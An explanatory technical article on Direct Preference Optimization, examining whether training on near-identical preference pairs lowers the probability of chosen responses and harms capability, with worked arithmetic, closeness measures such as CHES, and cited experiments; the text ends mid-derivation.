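# Near-indistinguishable preference pairs and capability loss in alignment training

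## How preference training works, and what the claim is

Preference training is a late stage in building a language model. Developers take a prompt with two responses, one labelled "chosen" and the other "rejected", and adjust the model to favour the chosen one. They use it to make models more helpful, more truthful or more cautious with dangerous requests. One widely used method, Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), needs only the probabilities the model gives the two responses.

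A common worry is that training on pairs of nearly identical responses lowers the probability of both responses and leaves the model less capable. Many developers discard these pairs, a practice that *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (Pang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) challenges. The worry combines several claims, and separating them takes a little arithmetic.

### How a model gives a response a probability

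A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each step the network turns the prompt and the text so far into a list of numbers, the hidden embedding, and computes from it a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each one conditional on the tokens before it:

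$$\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=\prod_{k=1}^{|y|}\pi_\theta(y_k\mid x,\,y_{<k})$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the response, $y_k$ its $k$-th token and $\theta$ the model's parameters. If a response has three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, its probability is 0.01.

Such products shrink quickly as responses get longer. If each token in a 100-token response has a probability of 0.61, the whole response has a probability of about 3 in 10²². Researchers therefore work with the natural logarithm, which turns the product into a sum. The log-probability of the three-token response is about −4.6, and that of the 100-token response is about −49. Log-probabilities are never positive, and each decrease of 1 divides the probability by about 2.7.

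The probabilities of all possible responses to a prompt sum to one, so if a chosen response becomes less likely, others must become more likely (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024, *Unintentional Unalignment*).

### SFT, the reference model and the pairs

Preference training rarely starts from a raw model. To build InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model from OpenAI, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, first had people write good responses and trained the model to reproduce them. This step, supervised fine-tuning (SFT), raises the log-probability of the given responses. They then trained the model on comparisons between outputs. Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues (2023), in *Zephyr*, used the same order for a small chat model and found that DPO without prior SFT taught the model almost nothing. After SFT, developers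 usually freeze one copy of the model as the reference model and continue training another, and DPO measures how much the second has changed from the first.

Much of the research on close pairs takes them from UltraFeedback, a preference dataset that Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023) built from 63,967 prompts. For each prompt, they drew four models at random from a pool of 17 and collected a response from each. They mixed model families and sizes in the pool so that the responses would differ. GPT-4 then scored every response from 1 to 5 on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness.

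To make a pair from four scored responses, Tunstall and colleagues took the one with the highest mean score as chosen and picked the rejected one at random from the other three, partly to make the training task harder. The rejected response is therefore the runner-up one time in three, and its score may be very close to the chosen response's. The rating gap is the chosen response's score minus the rejected one's.

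### The DPO loss

Learning from comparisons requires some rule that connects quality with choice. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model. It assumes that each response has a hidden numerical reward $r$, and that the probability of a rater preferring $y^+$ to $y^-$ is

$$p(y^+\succ y^-\mid x)=\frac{e^{r(x,y^+)}}{e^{r(x,y^+)}+e^{r(x,y^-)}}=\sigma\big(r(x,y^+)-r(x,y^-)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

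Equal rewards give a preference probability of 0.5, and a one-point lead raises it to 0.73. Adding ten points to both rewards doesn't change the probability, because it depends only on the difference between the rewards.

InstructGPT's developers fitted a separate reward model to the comparisons and then used reinforcement learning to raise the reward, with a penalty for drifting from the SFT model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that the separate reward model is unnecessary. Under that objective the best possible model has a known form: the reference model's probability times $e^{r/\beta}$, rescaled so that everything sums to one, where the constant $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Solving for the reward gives

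$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

The rescaling term $Z(x)$ depends on the prompt alone, so it cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other. What remains is the implicit reward margin $m$, and the DPO loss for one pair follows from it:

$$m=\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-\mid x)}\right],\qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\log\sigma(m)$$

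Suppose the reference model gives the chosen response a log-probability of −50 and the rejected one −52, and let $\beta$ be 0.1, the value in Zephyr's training. Before the first update the model and the reference model are identical, so the margin is 0 and the loss is log 2, or 0.693. Two quite different changes then lead to the same improvement:

| | Chosen | Rejected | Margin | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
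| Before training | −50 | −52 | 0 | 0.693 |
| Chosen rises, rejected falls | −46 | −56 | 0.8 | 0.371 |
| Both fall | −55 | −65 | 0.8 | 0.371 |

In the last row, the log-probability of the chosen response has fallen by 5 and that of the rejected response by 13, and 0.1 times the difference of 8 is 0.8. The loss has nearly halved, yet the chosen response is about 150 times less likely than before training. *Surgical Post-Training* (2026) cites this as a reason to think DPO is insufficient for reasoning tasks, where the correct answer should become more likely in absolute terms, not just relative to the rejected one. In the DPO runs it reports, the reward of chosen responses stopped growing late in training while that of rejected responses dropped steeply.

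The arithmetic shows only that the loss allows the chosen response to become less likely. Each DPO update pushes the probability of the chosen response up and that of the rejected one down with equal weight, and the weight shrinks as the margin grows. The chosen response can become less likely only if the push on one response also moves the other. Researchers call this coupling gradient entanglement.

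### Answer quality, safety and capability

Papers on preference training often report their results as "performance" or "alignment", and those words cover at least three different measurements.

Open-ended requests have no answer key, so researchers commonly use another language model to judge the answers. In AlpacaEval, the tested model and a baseline model respond to the same 805 instructions, and a judge built on GPT-4 Turbo gives the probability that it prefers the tested model's answer. The win rate is the average of these probabilities. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) showed that answer length easily distorts the win rate. The baseline model itself scored 22.9% when prompted for concise answers and 64.3% when prompted for detailed ones. The paper's length-controlled version fits a regression to the judge's preferences and sets the length term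 to zero, which narrowed the range to between 41.9% and 51.6%. Win rates also depend on the baseline. Zephyr scored 90.6% against an older OpenAI model, while a LLaMA-3-8B model that Pang and colleagues evaluated after DPO scored 16.8% against GPT-4 Turbo. Because the baselines differ, these scores can't be used to rank the two models.

Safety behaviour is separate from capability. *SORRY-Bench* (Xie, Qi and colleagues, 2024) tests models on 440 unsafe instructions, ten for each of 44 categories. A response counts as fulfilment if it contains substantial content that helps with the request, even after an apology or a warning; everything else counts as refusal. On prompts from this test, Razin and colleagues found that the refusal rate of Llama-3-8B-Instruct fell from 74.4% to 33.4% after DPO training that was meant to teach refusal. That is a serious failure, but it is a change in which requests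 the model fulfils, and the model's ability at tasks such as algebra may be unchanged.

General capability here means how well a model does on tasks with a checkable answer. *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced MMLU, a test of 15,908 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. The option letter with the highest probability counts as the model's answer, and guessing earns 25%. *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021) released GSM8K, a set of 8,500 grade-school maths problems that take two to eight steps. Developers can run such tests before and after DPO. *RoadMapper* (2026), for instance, reports that the GSM8K score fell from 79.83% to 78.11%.

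Capability lost through alignment training is called the alignment tax. Ouyang and colleagues used the term when InstructGPT did worse than GPT-3 on several public tests, including reading comprehension and French-to-English translation. They recovered much of the loss by mixing in updates on the original pretraining text. The tax can vary widely between tasks. In *The Alignment Tax Is Graded*, Yuan (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model on pairs about company filings, using length-normalised DPO with an added SFT term. Accuracy fell by 0.55 points at extracting fields from a filing, 3.5 points at writing tool calls, and 30 points at sorting requests into five categories.

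Some apparent losses come from how answers are formatted. Midway through Yuan's training, extraction accuracy was 62% under strict text matching but 99% when "Item 1" and "1" counted as the same answer. In *CantoneseLLM v2* (2026), a model's average over all benchmarks rose after DPO, but its score on a Hong Kong law test fell from 89.29 to 77.38 because 29 of its 84 responses did not begin with an option letter.

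The metrics that developers watch during training cannot replace any of these tests. *Ultra-DPO* (2026) describes a run in which the model kept getting better at ordering pairs it had not trained on, while its win rate against the reference model peaked and then declined. In *The Viscosity of Logic* (2026), larger DPO margins correlated with weaker results on logic probes across 13 measurements on LLaMA-2-7B (correlation −0.91). Capability measures can also conflict with each other. In the same paper, a Mistral-7B model reached its best GSM8K score at a setting where its logic probe scores were strongly negative.

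The meaning of a claim such as "close pairs harm alignment" depends on how harm is measured. In the main experiments of Pang and colleagues, it means lower scores from a judge model. They report results on MMLU, GSM8K and similar tests separately.

### The claim in four premises

In full, the claim about close pairs has four premises:

1. Close pairs are common in preference datasets, and developers can identify them.
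2. Training on them lowers the probability of both responses, the chosen one included.
3. The lost probability goes to worse responses.
4. The loss shows up in general capabilities.

The first premise depends on what "close" means. Pang and colleagues report that about half of UltraFeedback's pairs have ratings less than 1.0 apart, but even two responses with the same rating can be worded very differently. In 171 of Yuan's 549 training pairs, the responses have nearly identical wording, differing only in the name of a tool, yet one is plainly right and the other plainly wrong. Closeness can also be measured by comparing the model's hidden embeddings of the two responses, as the CHES score does. Evidence about pairs that are close on one of these measures does not necessarily apply to pairs that are close on another.

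Razin and colleagues use the term "likelihood displacement" for a fall in the probability of chosen responses while the loss improves. They call it benign if the probability moves to responses that are just as good, such as paraphrases, and catastrophic if it moves to much worse ones. The second premise can therefore hold without the third, and the third can hold without the fourth if the worse responses appear only for a narrow set of prompts, such as unsafe requests.

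Showing the fourth premise requires comparing training with the close pairs to otherwise identical training without them. A lower benchmark score after preference training is not enough, because the loss could have other causes. InstructGPT, for example, showed an alignment tax under a different method, reinforcement learning against a reward model.

Wrong labels are a second, separate source of harm. If a rater marks the worse response as chosen, DPO pushes the model towards it, however different the two responses are. The loss makes this worse because, as Rafailov and colleagues show, it gives more weight to pairs that the model ranks in the opposite order to their label. If the model favours the truly better response by a margin of 0.8, a correct label gets a weight of 0.31 and a flipped one gets 0.69. Pang and colleagues note that label noise is more likely where the rating gap is small,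 so the two problems overlap in practice. They still need different fixes, because swapping a wrong label reverses the direction of training but doesn't make the two responses any less similar.

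## How to measure the closeness of two responses

Two examples show why the choice of measure matters. In the first, the prompt asks how many pencils are in seven boxes of twelve. The chosen response is "Multiply 12 by 7. The answer is 84." and the rejected response is the same, except that it ends in 94. The two share seven of their eight words, but only the chosen one is right. In the second, a user asks how to get into a neighbour's house. The chosen response is "I can't help with breaking into a home." and the rejected one is "Sorry, but that would be illegal." These responses have no words in common but give essentially the same answer.

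Researchers have measured closeness in at least seven ways. Some compare quality scores, some compare the texts, and some need the model under training.

### Quality scores

The easiest measure to compute is the rating gap, the chosen response's rating minus the rejected response's. UltraFeedback and similar datasets already contain ratings, so it takes only one subtraction per pair. Pang and colleagues use it as their main measure of difficulty for this reason. The gap is never negative in their data.

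By this measure the refusal pair is close and the maths pair is far apart, provided that the rater notices the mistake. But two responses can have equal ratings and still differ in substance. A response that scores 5, 5, 5 and 1 on UltraFeedback's four criteria has the same mean as one that scores 4 on each. Pang and colleagues print some of the pairs with the smallest gaps. In one pair, both responses are edits of the same sentence, they differ only in using "into" or "to", and both are rated 8.0. In another, a user asks the model how it has been. One response explains that an AI has no feelings, the other is a cheerful "I'm doing well", and both are rated 7.0. A developer may well care which one a model learns to give.

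A reward model can supply the scores instead, and the gap is then its score for the chosen response minus its score for the rejected one. This takes more compute than looking up a rating, because the model has to be run on every response. The gap is negative when the model scores the rejected response higher. Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, treat a large negative gap as a possible sign of a wrong label. Reward models use different scales, so a gap of 1.0 under one model is not comparable with a gap of 1.0 under another, or with a rating gap of 1.0.

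### Wording and meaning

Edit distance is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one text into the other. A normalised version divides this number by a length, such as the length of the longer text, so that identical texts score 0 and texts with nothing in common score 1. With words as the unit, the maths pair scores 1/8 and the refusal pair 8/8. Edit distance is quick to calculate and needs no model, but it treats all words the same, so replacing 84 with 94 counts as much as replacing "into" with "to".

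To compare meaning, researchers measure the distance between the responses' text embeddings. A separate model turns each response into a vector (a list of numbers), placing texts with similar content near each other. This takes one pass through a fairly small model. The two refusals would probably be close, and so would the two maths responses, because one digit barely changes what a text is about. A developer therefore can't infer from a short distance whether both answers are right. The embedding model also has no part in the training, and it may place two responses close together that the model being trained represents quite differently.

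### Log-probability

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment*, compare how likely the reference model finds the two responses:

$$\big|\log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+\mid x)-\log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-\mid x)\big|$$

They set apart the pairs for which this log-probability gap is 3 or less, meaning that neither response is more than about 20 times as likely as the other. They call these pairs "noisy" but do not assume that the labels are wrong. DPO already computes these log-probabilities for its loss, so the measure takes almost no extra computation.

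Equal probability is weak evidence of similarity. A 100-token response at 0.61 per token and a 10-token response at 0.0074 per token both have a log-probability of about −49, but they could be entirely different answers. Nearly identical responses can also have very different log-probabilities. Suppose the reference model gives the right digit in the maths pair a probability of 0.95 and the wrong digit 0.002. The gap is then 6.2, so the pair counts as clean. Chen and colleagues call the gap an imperfect proxy for ambiguity, because leaving out the low-gap pairs did not reliably improve DPO.

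### How hard a pair is to learn

Closeness also matters because it might make a pair hard to learn. Gao and colleagues measure that difficulty directly with a pair's "learned step", the earliest training step after which its implicit reward margin stays above 0.4. They compute it only for pairs outside the training set. In one experiment, they tracked 300 UltraFeedback pairs through 40 training runs, using four models of 2 to 9 billion parameters and ten subsets of the data for each model. The learned steps ranged from 1 to 948. The models learned the pairs in much the same order in every run, so difficulty is at least partly a property of the pair.

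Computing the learned step takes a lot of compute because the model must be evaluated after every update. Gao and colleagues instead use the validation loss, which is a pair's DPO loss under a model trained on other pairs. They split the dataset into random halves, train one model on each half, and score each half with the model that has not seen it. They repeat this for three splits, which produces six models and three losses per pair, and average the three losses. The average validation loss and the average learned step correlated at 0.92 to 0.93 on each of the four models.

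A validation loss of 0.693 means a margin of zero, and a higher loss means that the models rank the rejected response above the chosen one. However, Gao and colleagues define difficult pairs by rank, for example as the half of the data with the highest loss. A pair that the models order correctly can therefore still count as difficult if its margin is smaller than that of most other pairs.

A pair of dissimilar responses can still be difficult if its label is wrong or its subject is beyond the model. Gao and colleagues report that maths questions are often difficult by this measure, and that training on the hardest 40% of pairs still did harm after their labels were flipped. The pencil pair could be easy for one model and difficult for another with weaker arithmetic.

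Length may also affect the learned step. In their training runs $\beta$ was 0.01, so a margin of 0.4 requires the chosen response to gain 40 more in log-probability than the rejected one. Two 200-token responses can reach that margin if the chosen one's log-probability rises by 0.1 per token and the rejected one's falls by the same amount. Two five-token responses would need changes of 4 per token.

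### The CHES score

Razin and colleagues derived a measure from their analysis of why chosen responses lose probability, which the next section explains. Their centered hidden embedding similarity, or CHES score, is

$$\mathrm{CHES}_x(y^+,y^-)=\Big\langle \sum_{k=1}^{|y^+|} h_{x,y^+_{<k}},\ \sum_{k'=1}^{|y^-|} h_{x,y^-_{<k'}}\Big\rangle-\Big\|\sum_{k=1}^{|y^+|} h_{x,y^+_{<k}}\Big\|^2$$

Each $h_{x,y_{<k}}$ is the hidden embedding from which the model predicts the $k$-th token of a response. Summing these embeddings over all positions gives one vector for the chosen response, $S^+$, and one for the rejected response, $S^-$. The first term is the inner product of the two vectors, which is the sum of their entry-by-entry products. It is large when both vectors are long and point in the same direction. The second term is the squared length of $S^+$. A higher score means the two responses are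 closer.

Real hidden embeddings have thousands of entries, but two are enough to see how the score works. If $S^+$ is (3, 1), its squared length is 10, and different rejected responses score as follows:

| Rejected response | $S^-$ | Inner product | CHES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical to the chosen one | (3, 1) | 10 | 0 |
| Nearby direction | (2, 2) | 8 | −2 |
| Perpendicular | (1, −3) | 0 | −10 |
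| Same direction, twice as long | (6, 2) | 20 | 10 |

Identical responses score 0, but a pair scores higher if the rejected response's vector points the same way as the chosen one's and is longer. The score also depends on which response is labeled as chosen. If the response with the vector (6, 2) were the chosen one and (3, 1) the rejected one, the score would be 20 − 40 = −20.

The two texts in the maths pair are the same up to the final number, so the model computes the same embeddings up to that point. The two sums are therefore almost equal, and the score is close to 0.

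The score simplifies the underlying theory, in which each product of two embeddings has its own coefficient between −2 and 2. Razin and colleagues set all the coefficients to one because most are positive (over 69% on average across their models and datasets). Computing the score takes a single pass of the model over the dataset, with no training.

That pass took Pang and colleagues 50 minutes on eight H100 GPUs when they computed CHES scores for 60,000 UltraFeedback pairs, while training on the whole dataset took about 40. They reported 20 minutes for validation losses. Because they took those losses from the earlier paper's release, that figure probably leaves out training the six models, which together amounts to three full runs.

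### Testing the measures by training on the pairs

Razin and colleagues tested whether CHES identifies the pairs whose chosen responses lose probability. They scored 5,000 random training pairs from UltraFeedback with the model they were about to train, then ranked the pairs by score. They took five subsets of 512 pairs each: those with the lowest scores, those with the highest, and those around the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles. They then trained the model with DPO on each subset separately, for one pass over the data, and recorded the average change in the log-probability of that subset's chosen responses. They ran each configuration three times.

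They repeated the procedure with two other rankings. One used normalised edit distance, because earlier work had attributed the problem to pairs with a small edit distance. The other used the inner product of the last hidden embeddings, the vectors the model computes after processing each full response.

The CHES ranking matched the results perfectly. The higher a subset's CHES scores, the more the log-probability of its chosen responses fell, and in the lowest-scoring subset it rose. Five subsets can be ordered in 120 ways, so a perfect match is unlikely to be luck even for a single model. Neither of the other rankings identified subsets with large declines. In almost every subset they produced, the chosen responses became more likely on average.

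The pattern was similar on AlpacaFarm, a dataset of 9,691 human preferences, and with a second loss, IPO, which trains towards a fixed margin instead of an ever larger one. The models were OLMo-1B, Gemma-2B and Llama-3-8B.

The experiment shows that edit distance is a poor guide to ordinary preference data, but it leaves open what happens in a dataset full of one-word differences. Razin and colleagues acknowledge that earlier work showed, in controlled settings, that training on pairs with a small edit distance can lower the probability of the chosen response. UltraFeedback may contain few such pairs, since its developers mixed different models so that the responses would differ. Even the 512 pairs with the smallest edit distance out of 5,000 may have much less in common than the two pencil answers.

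### How far CHES measures length

Razin and colleagues noticed that the rejected response is often the longer one in high-scoring pairs and the shorter one in low-scoring pairs. One of Gemma-2B's ten highest-scoring pairs consists of two fishtail braid tutorials, with 268 tokens in the chosen one and 564 in the rejected one. In one of Llama-3-8B's ten lowest-scoring pairs, the chosen response is a 508-token recipe for crab bisque, while the rejected response is 16 tokens long and contains no recipe.

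They trace this to the hidden embeddings, most of which point in broadly similar directions. For Llama-3-8B on UltraFeedback, over 99% of the inner products between embeddings of different responses are positive, so each extra token in the rejected response tends to raise the score.

An extreme case makes the effect clear. Suppose that all hidden embeddings were the same vector of length 1. The sum for each response would then depend only on its number of tokens, and the score would become

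$$\mathrm{CHES}=|y^+|\,\big(|y^-|-|y^+|\big)$$

A 200-token chosen response paired with a 400-token rejected one would score 40,000, whatever their content. Swapping the labels would change the score to −80,000. Real embeddings vary, so the actual score lies somewhere between a measure of length alone and a true comparison of content.

A high score does not even guarantee that the responses are similar in quality. One of Llama-3-8B's ten highest-scoring pairs answers a word problem about the price of birdhouses. The chosen response reaches the correct price of $32 in 210 tokens. The rejected response is 425 tokens long and muddled, using proportions that don't fit the problem.

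To remove the dependence on length, Razin and colleagues also define a normalised score that replaces the sums with averages:

$$\overline{\mathrm{CHES}}_x(y^+,y^-)=\langle \bar h^+,\bar h^-\rangle-\|\bar h^+\|^2$$

Here $\bar h^+$ and $\bar h^-$ are the average hidden embeddings of the two responses. In the extreme case above, every pair would score 0, but on real responses to unsafe prompts, two refusals or two compliant responses tend to have a higher normalised score than a refusal paired with a compliant response. The embeddings therefore carry information about content as well as length, and the refusal pair from the start of this section would probably count as close.

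The percentile experiment, however, used the score without normalisation and did not compare it with the simplest measure, the difference in length, so it cannot show how much of the perfect ranking comes from length alone. Length may also be part of the cause, because in the theory each additional token in the rejected response usually adds a term that lowers the probability of the chosen response. Ranking the same pairs by length difference would help show how much the embeddings add.

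### How common close pairs are, and how far the measures agree

The rating gap is the only one of these measures with a published count for a whole dataset. Pang and colleagues report the figure given earlier, that about half of UltraFeedback's pairs have a gap below 1.0, and a similar share for Argilla-7k, a dataset of 7,000 pairs. The UltraFeedback figure is lower in their own threshold test, where 18,653 of about 61,000 pairs (31%) have a gap below 1.0 and 30,653 (50%) have a gap below 1.5.

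The two statements are consistent if ratings come in half points, as in all the paper's printed examples. About half of the pairs then have a gap of 1.0 or less, and just under a third have a gap of less than 1.0. Between 6,000 and 7,400 pairs, or 10% to 12%, have a gap below 0.5, so with half-point ratings their two responses are rated the same. The printed ratings go up to 10, so all of these gaps are small.

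CHES and validation loss have no natural cut-off for counting "close" or "difficult" pairs. Researchers rank the pairs and choose a percentile, so the share of pairs given either label depends on that choice. The source of the responses also affects how close they are. When Razin and colleagues had an already cautious model write both responses to each unsafe prompt, both were refusals for over 70% of the prompts.

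Pang and colleagues also compared the rating gap with three other measures on UltraFeedback, reporting the direction of each relationship but no coefficients. They say the rating gap correlates positively with both the gap in reward-model scores and validation loss. The result for validation loss is puzzling, since a wider rating gap should go with a lower loss. Presumably they mean that both measures pick out the same pairs as hard.

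Embedding distance showed the opposite pattern, as pairs with wider rating gaps tended to have closer embeddings. Pang and colleagues call this counterintuitive and suspect the embedding model. A simpler explanation may be that a good and a bad answer can be similar in content, while two good answers to an open-ended question can differ far more. In one of the paper's widest-gap pairs, a user asks how many chloroplasts hyenas have. One response, rated 10, explains that animals have none, while the other, rated 2, puts the number at around 100. Both are short texts about hyenas and chloroplasts, so their embeddings are probably close.

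A finding about one kind of close pair therefore does not carry over to another. Pang and colleagues suggest that small-gap pairs harm DPO because they lower the probability of the chosen response. The percentile experiment supports that explanation only for pairs with high CHES scores. The comparison of measures on UltraFeedback did not include CHES, so whether pairs with similar ratings also tend to have high CHES scores would have to be tested separately.

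## Why training on similar responses can lower the probability of both

A model computes the probabilities of both responses in a pair from the same parameters, so an update that lowers one probability usually changes the other too. Whether the chosen response becomes less likely depends on how closely the two probabilities move together and on whether the push to raise the chosen response is stronger than the push to lower the rejected one.

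### One DPO step

The gradient of a log-probability is a list of numbers, one for each parameter, giving the rate at which the log-probability changes as that parameter increases. Let $g^+$ be the gradient for the chosen response and $g^-$ the gradient for the rejected one. A DPO step on a single pair changes the parameters by

$$\Delta\theta=C\,(g^+-g^-),\qquad C=\eta\,\beta\,\sigma(-m)$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $m$ the implicit reward margin. If the step is small, each log-probability changes by roughly the inner product of its own gradient with $\Delta\theta$. Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, used this approximation to derive the two changes:

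$$\Delta\log\pi(y^+\mid x)\approx C\big(\|g^+\|^2-\langle g^+,g^-\rangle\big)$$

$$\Delta\log\pi(y^-\mid x)\approx C\big(\langle g^+,g^-\rangle-\|g^-\|^2\big)$$

The squared lengths measure how each response's own part of the update changes its log-probability, and the inner product measures how that part changes the other response's log-probability. When the inner product is positive, lowering the rejected response's probability also lowers the chosen one's, an effect called gradient entanglement. The gap between the two log-probabilities grows by $C\|g^+-g^-\|^2$, which is never negative, whether each probability rises or falls.

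Three cases are possible. The changes below are in units of $C$:

| Squared length, chosen | Squared length, rejected | Inner product | Change in chosen | Change in rejected | Growth of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 9 | 2 | +2 | −7 | 9 |
| 4 | 9 | 5 | −1 | −4 | 3 |
| 9 | 4 | 5 | +4 | +1 | 3 |

The first row shows the result developers want. In the second row, the gradients have the same lengths as in the first but point in more similar directions, and both responses become less likely. In the third row, the chosen response's gradient is longer than the rejected response's, and both responses become more likely, which is a problem if the rejected response is unsafe.

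The chosen response loses probability only if the inner product exceeds $\|g^+\|^2$. Dividing by both lengths turns this into a condition on the cosine similarity of the gradients, which is 1 when they point in exactly the same direction:

$$\cos(g^+,g^-)>\frac{\|g^+\|}{\|g^-\|}$$

In the second row, the cosine is 0.83 and the ratio of lengths is 0.67. A cosine can't exceed 1, so the probability of the chosen response can fall only if the rejected gradient is longer than the chosen one.

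Both factors seem to be common. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026), who derive the same condition in *Towards Disentangled Preference Optimization Dynamics*, found that the two gradients were typically positively correlated during training. Yuan and colleagues often found that the rejected gradient was longer. When they trained Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B with DPO on TL;DR, a dataset of summaries, both log-probabilities tended to fall on the evaluation set, and the rejected one fell further.

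The formulas describe one pair and one small step of plain gradient descent. Real training averages over batches of pairs and takes thousands of steps, usually with an optimiser that rescales the update for each parameter. Chen and colleagues use the formulas to find the direction of drift and do not expect them to predict exact trajectories. They also point out that the direction can change, so the probability of the chosen response may fall early in training and hold steady later.

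### Why shared words matter

A response's log-probability is a sum over its tokens, so its gradient is too. For two 100-token responses, the inner product of the gradients is therefore the sum of 10,000 smaller inner products, one for each pairing of a token from one response with a token from the other.

These products can be negative or positive. Where the two pencil answers diverge, "84" and "94" compete for the same probability, so raising one lowers the other and the product is negative. Where both responses use the same word in a similar context, making the word more likely in one usually makes it more likely in the other, so the product is positive. If two long responses differ in one word, the positive products can easily outnumber the negative one, making the total large and positive even though the product is negative at the only difference that matters.

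Yuan and colleagues prove the negative case for a simplified model in which training changes only the last layer. Suppose each response is a single token and the model considers $M$ tokens equally likely. If $h$ is the hidden embedding, the inner product is $-\|h\|^2/M$ and each squared length is $\|h\|^2(M-1)/M$. With $M=10$ and $\|h\|^2=10$, the inner product is −1 and each squared length is 9, so the chosen token gains 10 and the rejected token loses 10.

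Tokens before the first difference have the same context in both responses, so their gradients are identical and cancel in $g^+-g^-$. Shared tokens after the difference have different contexts, so their gradients don't fully cancel.

For these later words, Yuan and colleagues borrow an assumption from earlier work by Pal and colleagues that each shared word is at least as likely after the chosen word as after the rejected one. In their analysis, training directly adjusts the scores from which the model computes its probabilities, as if both responses used the same scores at each position. Suppose the next shared word has a probability of 0.9 in the chosen response and 0.6 in the rejected one, with a single alternative taking the rest. The gradient for each response is its prediction error, which is (0.1, −0.1) for the chosen one and (0.4, −0.4) for the rejected one. The squared length of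 the chosen gradient is 0.02 and the inner product of the two gradients is 0.08, so the word's log-probability in the chosen response changes by 0.02 − 0.08 = −0.06. The upward push is weak because the word already has a high probability in the chosen response, and the downward push from the rejected response is four times as strong.

The chosen response gains 1 at the differing word if the two options were equally likely. About 17 shared words like the one above would cancel that gain. By this account, the pencil pair should do little harm because only a full stop follows the number, while a one-word difference near the start of a long answer should do more.

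Yuan and colleagues tested these predictions by training GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, to label tweets as positive or negative. The chosen response gave the right label and the rejected one the wrong label, in four formats:

- a single word ("Positive")
- a short ending ("Positive sentiment")
- a longer ending ("Positive sentiment based on my judgement")
- a sentence with shared words on both sides of the label

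The chosen response became more likely in the single-word format but less likely with the short ending, and its probability fell further with the longer one. The cosine similarity of the gradients rose from negative for single words to positive with the short ending, and was higher still with the longer one. Within the full sentences, the gradients for "positive" and "negative" had a negative inner product, while the cosine similarity for some identical words was close to 1.

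In the experiment, the formula ranked the formats correctly but gave the wrong threshold for when the chosen response becomes less likely. With both the short and the longer ending, the measured inner product stayed below that threshold, so the chosen response should have become more likely, but its probability fell. Yuan and colleagues suggest that the small-step approximation was too loose.

### The embedding account

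Razin and colleagues explain the drop in probability using the model's internal vectors. For each token $z$ in its vocabulary, a model stores a vector $W_z$, called the token's unembedding. The token's score is the inner product of $W_z$ with the hidden embedding, and a higher score means a higher probability.

In a real network, the hidden embeddings are the output of many layers with shared weights. The theory leaves those layers out and treats each hidden embedding as a parameter that training can move directly. It also assumes extremely small steps. For a single pair of one-token responses, the rate of change of the chosen token's log-probability is then proportional to

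$$\big\langle W_{y^+}-\overline W,\;W_{y^+}-W_{y^-}\big\rangle+\big(1-\pi(y^+\mid x)+\pi(y^-\mid x)\big)\|h\|^2$$

where $\overline W$ is the average of all unembeddings, weighted by the tokens' current probabilities. The second term comes from training the unembeddings and always helps the chosen token. The first comes from moving the hidden embedding and can be negative.

Training moves the hidden embedding in the direction $W_{y^+}-W_{y^-}$, away from the rejected token and towards the chosen one. Any token that lies further along the same direction gains even more. Suppose the unembeddings of three tokens lie at 0, 1 and 6 along this direction, and an update moves the hidden embedding by 0.1. The scores then rise by 0, 0.1 and 0.6:

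| Token | Position | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejected | 0 | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| Chosen | 1 | 0.60 | 0.51 |
| A third token | 6 | 0.30 | 0.42 |

The chosen token was 6 times as likely as the rejected one and is now 6.6 times as likely, so the preference loss has fallen. But both tokens have lost probability to the third. This example leaves out the update to the unembeddings, which would offset some or all of the chosen token's drop in probability.

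If the hidden embedding stays fixed, only the helpful term remains. Razin and colleagues prove that the chosen token then cannot lose probability when the model trains on a single pair of one-token responses. This fits the favourable result that Yuan and colleagues derived for a model in which only the last layer changes. If the hidden embeddings can change too, the chosen token can lose probability even when the responses are one token long.

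Razin and colleagues checked this on Persona, a dataset in which the model answers with one token whether it agrees with a statement. They gave each model one pass of SFT on the chosen tokens, then trained it with DPO on a single random prompt. In every run, the chosen token's probability dropped by at least 0.21 at some point in training. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" dropped from 0.99 to 0.03, averaged over ten prompts. These words are opposites, so the chosen response can become less likely even when the pair isn't close in meaning. In the GPT-2 experiment, by contrast, the single-word chosen response became more likely. Whether a one-token answer becomes more or less likely seems to depend on where the tokens lie in the model's embedding space.

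Longer responses add two groups of terms, which connect the theory to the CHES score. The chosen response's log-probability falls faster the larger this quantity is:

$$\sum_{k,k'}\alpha^-_{k,k'}\big\langle h_{x,y^+_{<k}},h_{x,y^-_{<k'}}\big\rangle-\sum_{k,k'}\alpha^+_{k,k'}\big\langle h_{x,y^+_{<k}},h_{x,y^+_{<k'}}\big\rangle$$

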